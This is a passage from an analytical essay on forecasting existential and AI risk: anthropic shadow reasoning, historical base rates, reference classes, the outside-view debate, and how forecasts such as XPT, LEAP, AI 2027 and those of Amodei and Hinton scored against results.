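To check this with the planets, suppose P is either 50% or 10%, and we have no idea which, while Q is 10% in both cases.

| Out of 1,000 planets | No catastrophe | Catastrophe with survivors | Catastrophe without survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P is 50% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| If P is 10% | 900 | 10 | 90 |

Someone on a planet with no past catastrophe should compare 900 with 500. Her clean record favours the lower risk by a factor of 1.8, so the chance that P is 10% rises from 50% to 64%. Q makes no difference, because the planets in the first column never had a catastrophe to survive. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the same forum, describes a catastrophe that turns the sky green instead of killing everyone. The 900 and the 500 would be the same, and nobody would think a blue sky made her records misleading.

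The anthropic shadow argument seems convincing because it takes survival as given. Among planets with survivors, 91% have a clean record if P is 50% and 99% do if P is 10%, a ratio of only about 1.09, so a clean record barely helps to distinguish the two values of P. But survival is also more likely when catastrophes are rare. At the lower risk 910 planets have survivors, compared with 550 at the higher, a ratio of about 1.65. Multiplying the two ratios gives the original 1.8.

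Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that defenders of the anthropic shadow overlook the evidence from survival itself. He says that people with a long enough record should expect the true rate of catastrophes to be close to the rate they observe.

He also considers the objection that survival is special because we couldn't have observed anything else. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens to wipe anyone out. Jill could have found Earth dead, so her evidence isn't misleading. She sees that life on Earth has survived and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about the history of both planets. They differ only in knowing which of the two people they are, which has nothing to do with volcanoes, so they should give the same estimate.

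Defenders of the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. The net catches only long fish, so we can't infer from the catch how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas agrees, but points out that the example assumes the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Survival is more like the second net, because the risk of catastrophe affects whether anyone is alive to ask about it.

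*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with a version of Russian roulette that has two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and, if they survive, either keeps that gun or switches for a second round. Players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. Players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they have to survive the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. Keeping the gun is better because surviving the first round is evidence that it is the safer one.

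Failed predictions of apocalypse therefore count as evidence, as Briggs says, but like the run of AI models that caused no disaster, they count mainly against high estimates of the risk. If 100 prophets each named a different date and had a 5% chance of being right, humanity had only a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 0.1% chance of being right, which would still be alarming, humanity's chance of survival was 90%.

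### What remains of the shadow

The formula still correctly describes what survivors should expect to find. If physicists learned from another source that P was 50%, they shouldn't be surprised by a quiet past. They would be making a mistake only if they used the formula to raise an estimate they had already based on that past.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the original argument works under two assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that somebody would be around at this stage of history however dangerous the universe was. The second is that we should reason as if we could only have been one of the observers living at the same stage of their planet's history as we are. Our existence would then tell us nothing about the risk. But the paper argues that it is arbitrary to leave out observers who lived earlier, and that nobody has said what "the same stage"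 would mean for aliens. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* goes further and argues that both main rules for this kind of reasoning, including the self-sampling assumption that MacAskill used, imply that there is no anthropic shadow.

Another worry is that our luck has hidden how fragile the world is. *A Pin and a Balloon* suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off, just as a pinprick bursts an overfilled balloon. Whether this is plausible depends on how we survived. One reader of the paper gave the example of a tank that came through a dozen battles because every shell missed. Its survival is no reason to think its armour is weaker or stronger than that of other tanks. Similarly, a long period without large asteroid impacts is evidence about how often they occur, but it doesn't show how well a modern society would cope with one.

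The most important limit is that a record covers only the dangers that existed during the period it spans. Thomas reworks a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 7 in 100,000, we should have expected about 14 extinctions by now, and our chance of surviving would have been less than one in a million. So the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. Even if they had brought an alarmingly high 0.5% risk of extinction every year, we would still have had a 67% chance of surviving this long.

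### How the rate depends on the threshold

Because humans have never gone extinct, forecasters often count smaller disasters instead. For *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI at Berkeley, collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour from lists on Wikipedia and compared the deaths with the world population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. They include both world wars, the Spanish flu and several famines in India and China. The rates are very different for other thresholds.

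| Share of humanity killed in under ten years | Yearly probability | Probability within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 8% | 88% |
| At least 1% | 2% | 40% |
| At least 10% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Everyone | No cases | No estimate |

Steinhardt extrapolated the figure for disasters that kill 10% of humanity. A disaster ten times as deadly seemed to be about a tenth as common, so Steinhardt went from 2% to 0.2%. Nothing on the list has killed a tenth of humanity since 1500, and only two earlier events did, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Counting these two plagues over the roughly 2,250 years the list covers gives about 0.09% a year, less than half of Steinhardt's figure.

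The pattern must break down somewhere before 100% of people are killed. Killing everyone is ten times worse than killing a tenth, so extending the pattern would put the yearly risk of extinction at 0.02%, which would mean 40 extinctions over 200,000 years. One reason it breaks down is that a disease that kills too many people runs out of people to infect. Steinhardt makes this point about animal species, and adds that diseases and predators are much more likely to wipe out a species if they can live on others in the meantime. To move from a rate for large disasters to a rate for extinction, a forecaster needs to explain how the last survivors would die.

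The choice of period matters too. The list has more disasters in the century before 1950, although Steinhardt suspects that this is because people kept better records. The last of the 11 ended in 1945. If the rate were still 2% a year, there would be a 20% chance of going 80 years without another, so the gap since 1945 is only weak evidence that the world has become safer. Better ways of growing and storing food also support that view, since they probably explain why famines have become rarer.

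### The reference class problem

A forecaster who has settled on an event and a period still has to decide which past cases to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is to reach 80. The insurer has good records for 60-year-olds, for smokers and perhaps for marathon runners, and each set gives a different probability. A class that fits the customer more closely contains fewer people, and hardly anyone belongs to all three groups.

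Philosophers first discussed the reference class problem as a difficulty for definitions of probability as a frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that other accounts of probability also face it, or avoid it only by giving no guidance about what to believe. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. A man can have one probability of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and both can be correct. This removes the contradiction, but an insurer still has to decide what to charge a man who does both.

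In arguments about AI, "reference class tennis" is a dispute in which each side can keep answering the other's base rate indefinitely with one drawn from different examples. One side says that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none has wiped out humanity, so the base rate is zero. The other replies that whenever a more intelligent kind of human appeared, the earlier kind eventually vanished, so the base rate is close to 100%.

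They would do better to examine the reference classes. Most of the hundred inventions, such as the printing press, had no obvious way of killing everyone, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about an invention that might. The list of extinct human species has problems too. A species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor, and Steinhardt doubts that we should call this a catastrophe. None of those species designed its successor or had a chance to test it first.

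Large animals provide a better record of what happens when a more capable species arrives. About 34% of the world's larger mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as modern humans spread. Only 5% of the species in southern Africa and Arabia disappeared, compared with about two-thirds in Australia and North America. Among species that weighed over a tonne, 79% disappeared. Following a review of the evidence, Steinhardt attributes the pattern mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. African animals had evolved alongside people and their ancestors, so they had time to develop defences. The question for AI is then whether people will have time to adapt to it, which is easier to argue about than whether AI is "really" a technology or a species.

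People can also divide failed apocalypses into narrower classes. One of Briggs's readers suggested that AI resembled the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, when small groups with better technology overwhelmed large societies, at least as much as it resembled the coming of a god. An Aztec who dismissed the danger because the priests had always been wrong about the end of the world would have made a terrible mistake, but the reader chose this example because the danger was real.

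*Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who compare AI researchers to doomsday prophets, separates religious predictions from those that many experts supported. It gives four examples of expert-supported predictions, about overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, and counts all but overpopulation as real threats. The distinction makes sense because physicists and priests use different methods. But the four examples came from memory, and few scientists thought that a damaged ozone layer would kill everyone. The examples show that experts have been right about serious dangers, a much weaker claim than that they have been right about extinction.

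### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from similar past cases, and the inside view when they predict from the workings of the case at hand. The outside view has a good reputation because of experiments on everyday projects. In 1994 the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues reported that students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took more than 55. The students had thought about their own plans rather than how long theses usually take.

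Robin Hanson took an outside view of advanced AI in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He treated the history of the economy as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by the arrival of farming and of industry. By his figures, each of these changes made the economy grow at least 60 times faster. After a third change of that size, an economy that doubles every 15 years would double every three months. But no single village or workshop took over the world in the earlier changes, because other people copied the new methods. Hanson therefore expected the gains from AI to spread through the economy too, and doubted that one small project could suddenly overtake everyone else.

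Yudkowsky answered that farming, industry and AI were too few and too different to form a useful class. The outside view works well for estimating how long a thesis will take, because a new thesis resembles old ones in nearly every way that affects the time. But the human brain that produced the inventions stayed much the same through all of Hanson's examples, while an AI that could improve its own design would change the inventor too. In such a case, Yudkowsky thought, people should look at the causes and make only rough predictions about the direction of change, not about dates or amounts.

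Hanson replied that a theory devised for a single future event is hard to trust. He wanted theorists to use concepts that had already worked well on events we can check, as the concepts of economics have.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a real weakness in the other's method. Hanson's two earlier changes can't support a confident forecast about who will benefit from the next one, and a different historian might have counted writing or the steam engine instead. Yudkowsky's argument depends instead on how quickly an AI could turn better research into still better research, and he had no measurements of that. A listener in 2008 had good reason to be unsure about both forecasts, and could reasonably have asked Hanson for more cases and Yudkowsky for an earlier event that his theory explained better than economics did.

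In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, recommended dropping the term "outside view" and saying which method one means. He observed that people had started using the term for more than comparison with a reference class. They also used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds weird. Forecasting research supports comparison with a reference class, at least for short-term questions, and people were invoking that support for the other methods too.

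This is good advice for both sides. Someone who says "On the outside view, AI won't cause a disaster" may mean that no past invention has caused one, that most economists aren't worried, or that the idea resembles a religion. A critic can check the first claim by looking at the record of inventions and the second by asking economists. The third gives no probability until someone counts how often ideas that resemble religions turn out to be true.

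### How often progress jumps

There is something like a base rate for disputes about whether a change will be abrupt. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, and Katja Grace summarised the work in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The researchers collected suggestions of abrupt advances and looked for something measurable in each, such as the size of ships or the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 120 units at once, that would be a jump of about 120 years.

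A study of 38 trends found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one trend equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These include the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and just over half had a jump of some kind. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year and a 2% chance of any jump.

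Over 30 years, these rates give a 3% chance of a large jump in a particular trend and a 45% chance of a jump of any size. Both are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers looked for trends that people already thought had jumped.

A forecaster who uses these rates needs to say in advance which measure she means, because someone who follows 50 separate measures of AI has about a 5% chance each year of seeing a large jump in at least one. A jump in a measure may also change very little. The *Great Eastern* was far bigger than any earlier ship, but it lost money and shipbuilders didn't match its size for decades. Conversely, an economy that grew a little faster every year could transform the world without a jump, so a low rate of jumps doesn't count against most dramatic forecasts about growth.

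### Using several classes at once

When no reference class fits well, a forecaster can use several and weight each by how much she trusts it. Suppose she wants a starting probability that some powerful new technology will eventually wipe out humanity. The weights below are invented, and she should write down her own before calculating the result.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
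| Major inventions | None of 100 has done so | 1% | 60% |
| Inventions that might be able to kill everyone | Neither of 2 has done so yet | 8% | 30% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 34% of larger mammal species died out | 34% | 10% |

The 1% comes from Laplace's rule, which gives 1/102. For the class with only two members, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, it would give 25%, almost entirely because it starts from 50%. She starts from 1 in 10 instead, so the formula for failed attempts gives 1/12, or about 8%.

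The weighted average is 6.5%, but more than half of this comes from the mammals, to which she gave a weight of only 10%. She should therefore test how the total changes with the doubtful numbers. If she gives the mammals a weight of 2%, uses the African rate of 5% and starts the second class from 1 in 100, the total falls to about 1%. If she gives them 20%, uses the Australian rate of 68% and accepts the 25% from Laplace's rule, it rises to about 21%. In both cases, she keeps the other two weights in the same proportion to each other. Reporting 6.5% without the range from 1% to 21% would be misleading.

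A range this wide still limits what people can claim without further evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 50% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 if she starts from 1%, and about 4 if she starts from 21%. Someone who puts it at 0.1% needs evidence against the risk, with a ratio of about 10 if he starts from 1% and about 266 if he starts from 21%. Both estimates fall outside the range, so each person should explain what they know about the technology that the reference classes leave out.

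Forecasters can also try to narrow the range by asking what the worst cases have in common, as Steinhardt did with his list of disasters and extinctions. He argues that being new doesn't by itself put a technology far above the base rate, since none of the many past technologies has killed 1% of humanity in under a decade. The worst disasters mostly came from large natural events, self-replicating organisms whose victims had no defences, or well-organised groups seeking land or power. He thinks AI could resemble the last two, because it can copy itself and people may train it to coordinate. He put the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years at 5% from the historical rate alone, and personally added another 10% for AI.

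The 10% is his judgement and doesn't follow from the table of disasters. But he has said which features of AI led him to it, so a critic can argue that copies of a program would be easy to find and delete, or that AI systems will be worse at working together than he expects. If either argument succeeds, plagues and invasions should be given less weight as a guide to AI.

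## Checking both kinds of forecast against results

Reference classes give forecasters a starting point, but some recent forecasts about AI and other technologies are now old enough to check against results. Critics tend to check only the forecasts of dramatic change. But anyone who predicted in 2022 that no AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2035 was proved wrong in July 2025. A fair test scores both kinds of forecast by the same rules and penalizes expecting too little change as much as expecting too much.

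### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

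Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results of the olympiad and of three tests of language models. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
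| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', and likelihood ratios measure by how much. For MATH the ratio is 21.4 divided by 9.3, or 2.3. The other three are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, and multiplying all four gives about 65. That would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. If they amount to one surprise instead of four, the ratio is only about 3.

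Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' views on AI now deserve almost no weight. A ratio between 3 and 65 is a good reason to prefer the experts on the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to prefer them on the danger from AI, which also depends on laws, companies and how quickly people adopt the technology. The experts also expected slower progress than occurred.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that people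 exaggerate technological change, or that they underestimate it.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, the Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

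### How the no-change rule can win and still fail

The Institute attributes the two rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On a set like that, a rule can get the best overall score while missing every large change.

Suppose a tournament asks about 100 possible changes, of which five happen. The no-change rule gives each a 2% chance. A forecaster who knows something about the subject gives 70% to each of the five that happen, but she overestimates the rest, giving them 25% each. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

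| | No-change rule | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 95 that didn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0625 |
| Average score on the 5 that did | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Average score on all 100 | 0.048 | 0.064 |

The rule wins overall, although its score on the five changes is more than ten times worse than the forecaster's. If only those five would have altered anybody's plans, the forecaster was more useful. A grader could give more weight to the important questions, and if each of the five counted as ten, the forecaster would win easily. But the grader has to set the weights before the outcomes are known, or he will be tempted to call whatever happened important.

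The result also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Under this score, the no-change rule would still beat the forecaster if it gave change a 2% probability but would lose if it gave 0.1%, although the Brier score would still put it ahead. People who forecast continuity often say that something "won't happen", and if it does happen, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% more heavily than one of 2%.

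Forecasting platforms could make such comparisons easier by publishing the share of their questions that resolve "No". In the example that share is 95%, so someone who knew only that number could give every question a 5% chance of "Yes" and score 0.0475, slightly better than the no-change rule. A forecaster who can't beat that score hasn't yet shown any knowledge of the individual questions.

### A year of results on fast-moving quantities

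A survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, tests the no-change rule on quantities that change quickly. Around the start of 2025, 421people forecast the year-end values of several measures of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. The no-change forecast in this table is the latest value the survey gave, including scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while people were answering.

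| | No-change forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
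| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks, the no-change rule was wrong by an average of 30 percentage points and the median forecast by 10. On public concern, the rule was wrong by only about 0.2 points and the forecasters by 1.4. Both results are typical of the rule. If a tournament had 100 questions like the one about public concern and four like those about benchmarks, the rule's errors would add up to about 140 points and the forecasters' to about 180, so the rule would win on total error.

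Even the trend rule failed on revenue. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many of the respondents who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

Half of these forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They still predicted only about half the actual revenue. Those who thought the machines would arrive by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the year's results didn't favour either group. As Epoch AI points out, someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores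 to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers would rise to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but one event is only slight evidence of that. Events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so a single one can't show whether the forecast should have been 30% or 60%.

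### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Institute has also run regular surveys of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. The experts take some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel is new, but a few of its forecasts about benchmarks can already be compared with results.

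In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

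A reader of that report replied that the set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, so the experts were off by three problems on one test. That is a fair caution about the size of the error, but the score they expected in 2030 still came about five years early.

Another error appeared even sooner. METR's time horizon measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before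 the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

The panel's longer forecast looks slow for the same reason. The median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, and one model had just doubled the horizon. An expert who still says 2030 after seeing that result is predicting a sharp slowdown and should say what will cause it. The median superforecaster was less cautious than the median expert and said 2028.

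Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than experts did. Panellists rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups treated the intervening months as evidence rather than waiting until 2040 to revise their forecasts.

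Some of the panel's questions are hard to score. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that one question was so long and complex that respondents had probably misread it. titotal recommended asking people directly how likely they thought various rates of progress were, and scoring them with separate questions. The Institute corrected the wording in its report but said its main findings stood. The complaint matters for grading because predicting what the panel's own members will say isn't quite the same as predicting what AI will do.

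Sometimes an event almost fits a question. The Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was an even chance by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic had already released both, so the question stayed open. A grader who wanted to reward those who expected early restrictions could argue that the order was close enough, but would then also have to accept near misses that favoured the other side.

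### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made many predictions with specific dates. It predicted that coding agents would speed up AI research enough in 2027 for AI to pass the human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

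At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18.5 months. The 27 months from April 2025 to mid-2027 become almost 42, which moves the human level to the autumn of 2028. But in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, mostly after 2025, so the pace in 2025 is only weak evidence about whether that speed-up will happen.

The grade also hides some large differences between measures. The score for "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up programmers' work, was only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level. They had published before METR reported that AI tools had slowed programmers down in one experiment. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about as high as it had originally believed it was in early 2025.

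Suppose a forecaster predicts that programmers will go from working 10% faster with AI to working 30% faster, but they actually go from 5% slower to 10% faster. Measured from her starting point, there has been no progress, yet uplift rose by 15 of the predicted 20 points. She was wrong about the present and roughly right about the rate of change. A critic should record both, because she may well have used the same mistaken starting figure to work out her dates.

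Later evidence fits the scenario somewhat better. The author who replied on Second Thoughts said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction, and further ahead than when the team did its grading. A reader who had a chatbot repeat the exercise for March 2026 got 70%, though this isn't really an independent audit. The authors had earlier pushed back their own forecasts, to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and around 2034 for superintelligence, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian report based on a Guardian article. By the time of their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their dates had moved slightly earlier again.

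Outside critics' claims are harder to grade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, which can't be scored. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, objected more usefully that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that society's enormous inertia would slow any thorough change. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 2025. AI agents advanced greatly in coding and research, but shoppers showed little interest in OpenAI's checkout service, and browsers run by AI agents had trouble attracting users.

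It is also hard to say what would count as failure for AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, says the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. If so, a 2027 without dramatic change would count less against the team's forecast than the title suggests. But the team benefited from the attention that a definite year attracts, so it can't reasonably ask graders to ignore the year. The best solution is to grade the probabilities the team gave for each date and treat the story as an illustration.

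Kokotajlo's earlier record is one reason people took *AI 2027* seriously. In 2021 he wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, judges that the post got nearly everything right. He admits that American controls on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived in late 2022, when Kokotajlo had expected them in 2024 and 2025. He also admits that a predicted wave of AI-generated propaganda failed to appear. The post was impressive for something written before ChatGPT, but many people speculated about AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo became famous partly because his guesses turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test, because readers chose to follow it before they knew the results.

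*Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade in importance), two as open and two as too early to grade. An admirer could report this as three out of four by leaving out the last two groups, while a critic could report it as three out of eight, though "on track" doesn't yet mean right. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to favour the result he prefers.

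### Amodei on code and Hinton on radiologists

Dramatic forecasts often combine a claim about what AI can do with a claim about what people will do as a result. Two well-known forecasts show why a grader should judge these claims separately.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. If he meant code written by programmers everywhere, the 90% prediction had failed by that September. Anthropic itself came much closer. Observer reports that Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so Cherny's remark was probably imprecise or true of only part of the company. Both figures come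 from a firm that sells the product.

So Amodei was wrong about the date and the scale, but he had noticed a real change that many people doubted. How that change affects programmers is a separate question. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of her week writing code, and AI takes over all of that work without creating any more for her. She could then finish her usual work in 70% of the time, or do about 43% more in a week. That would be a large gain, but someone who heard that AI wrote all her code might have expected her to lose her job. Amodei said that people would still need to specify what a program should do. In January 2026 he went further and forecast that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, which puts the deadline in January 2027.

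The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs became good at finding particular diseases in scans, but they didn't surpass radiologists at the whole job within five years. Radiologists were in short supply when doctors who had begun training in 2016 qualified.

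The forecast about capability was therefore too early, and the advice to stop training radiologists was worse. Besides reading images, radiologists perform procedures and talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need somebody to take responsibility for the diagnosis. If software makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may also order more scans. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. That explains the mistake, but his advice still amounted to a forecast about jobs.

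Forecasters underestimated what AI could do at the olympiad and overestimated its effects on propaganda and radiologists. But errors don't always follow this pattern. People who were unusually excited about AI still expected far too little revenue from it, and Hinton's forecast about capability was not too cautious. A grader should keep errors about capability separate from errors about effects on the world, without assuming which direction either will go.

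### Forecasts about forecasting

In 2025, Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts the dispute and describes a test that could help settle it.

Cowen looks much closer so far. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won a seasonal forecasting competition on the website Metaculus in September 2026, and other systems came second and fifth. According to the same article, a July analysis by the Institute had suggested that AI matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

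People haven't quite lost their lead, though. In another contest on the same site, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the difference statistically insignificant, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Whether AI has matched the best forecasters depends on whether we compare it with the average professional or the best one. By either standard, Silver's forecast of 10 to 15 years could now be right only if progress almost stopped.

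### What a few years can show about 2050 or 2100

The Institute looked in the 2022 tournament for signs that people who did well on questions about 2024 could be trusted more about 2100. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter's estimates weren't consistently higher or lower than the least accurate quarter's.

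This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants were nearly all about equally accurate and, with only 38 questions, much of the difference between them was probably luck. If half the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which could easily go undetected in a study of 169 people. So the tournament doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, but it does mean that neither side can claim the better forecasters' support.

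The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is about 1% of the time from 2022 to 2100.

A few years without a disaster provide almost no evidence about how likely rare disasters are. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progressed slowly, and 1% if it progressed rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Suppose one person uses the lower figures and another uses the higher ones, and 2030 passes without a catastrophe. The first person gave that outcome a 99.92% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is about 1.01.

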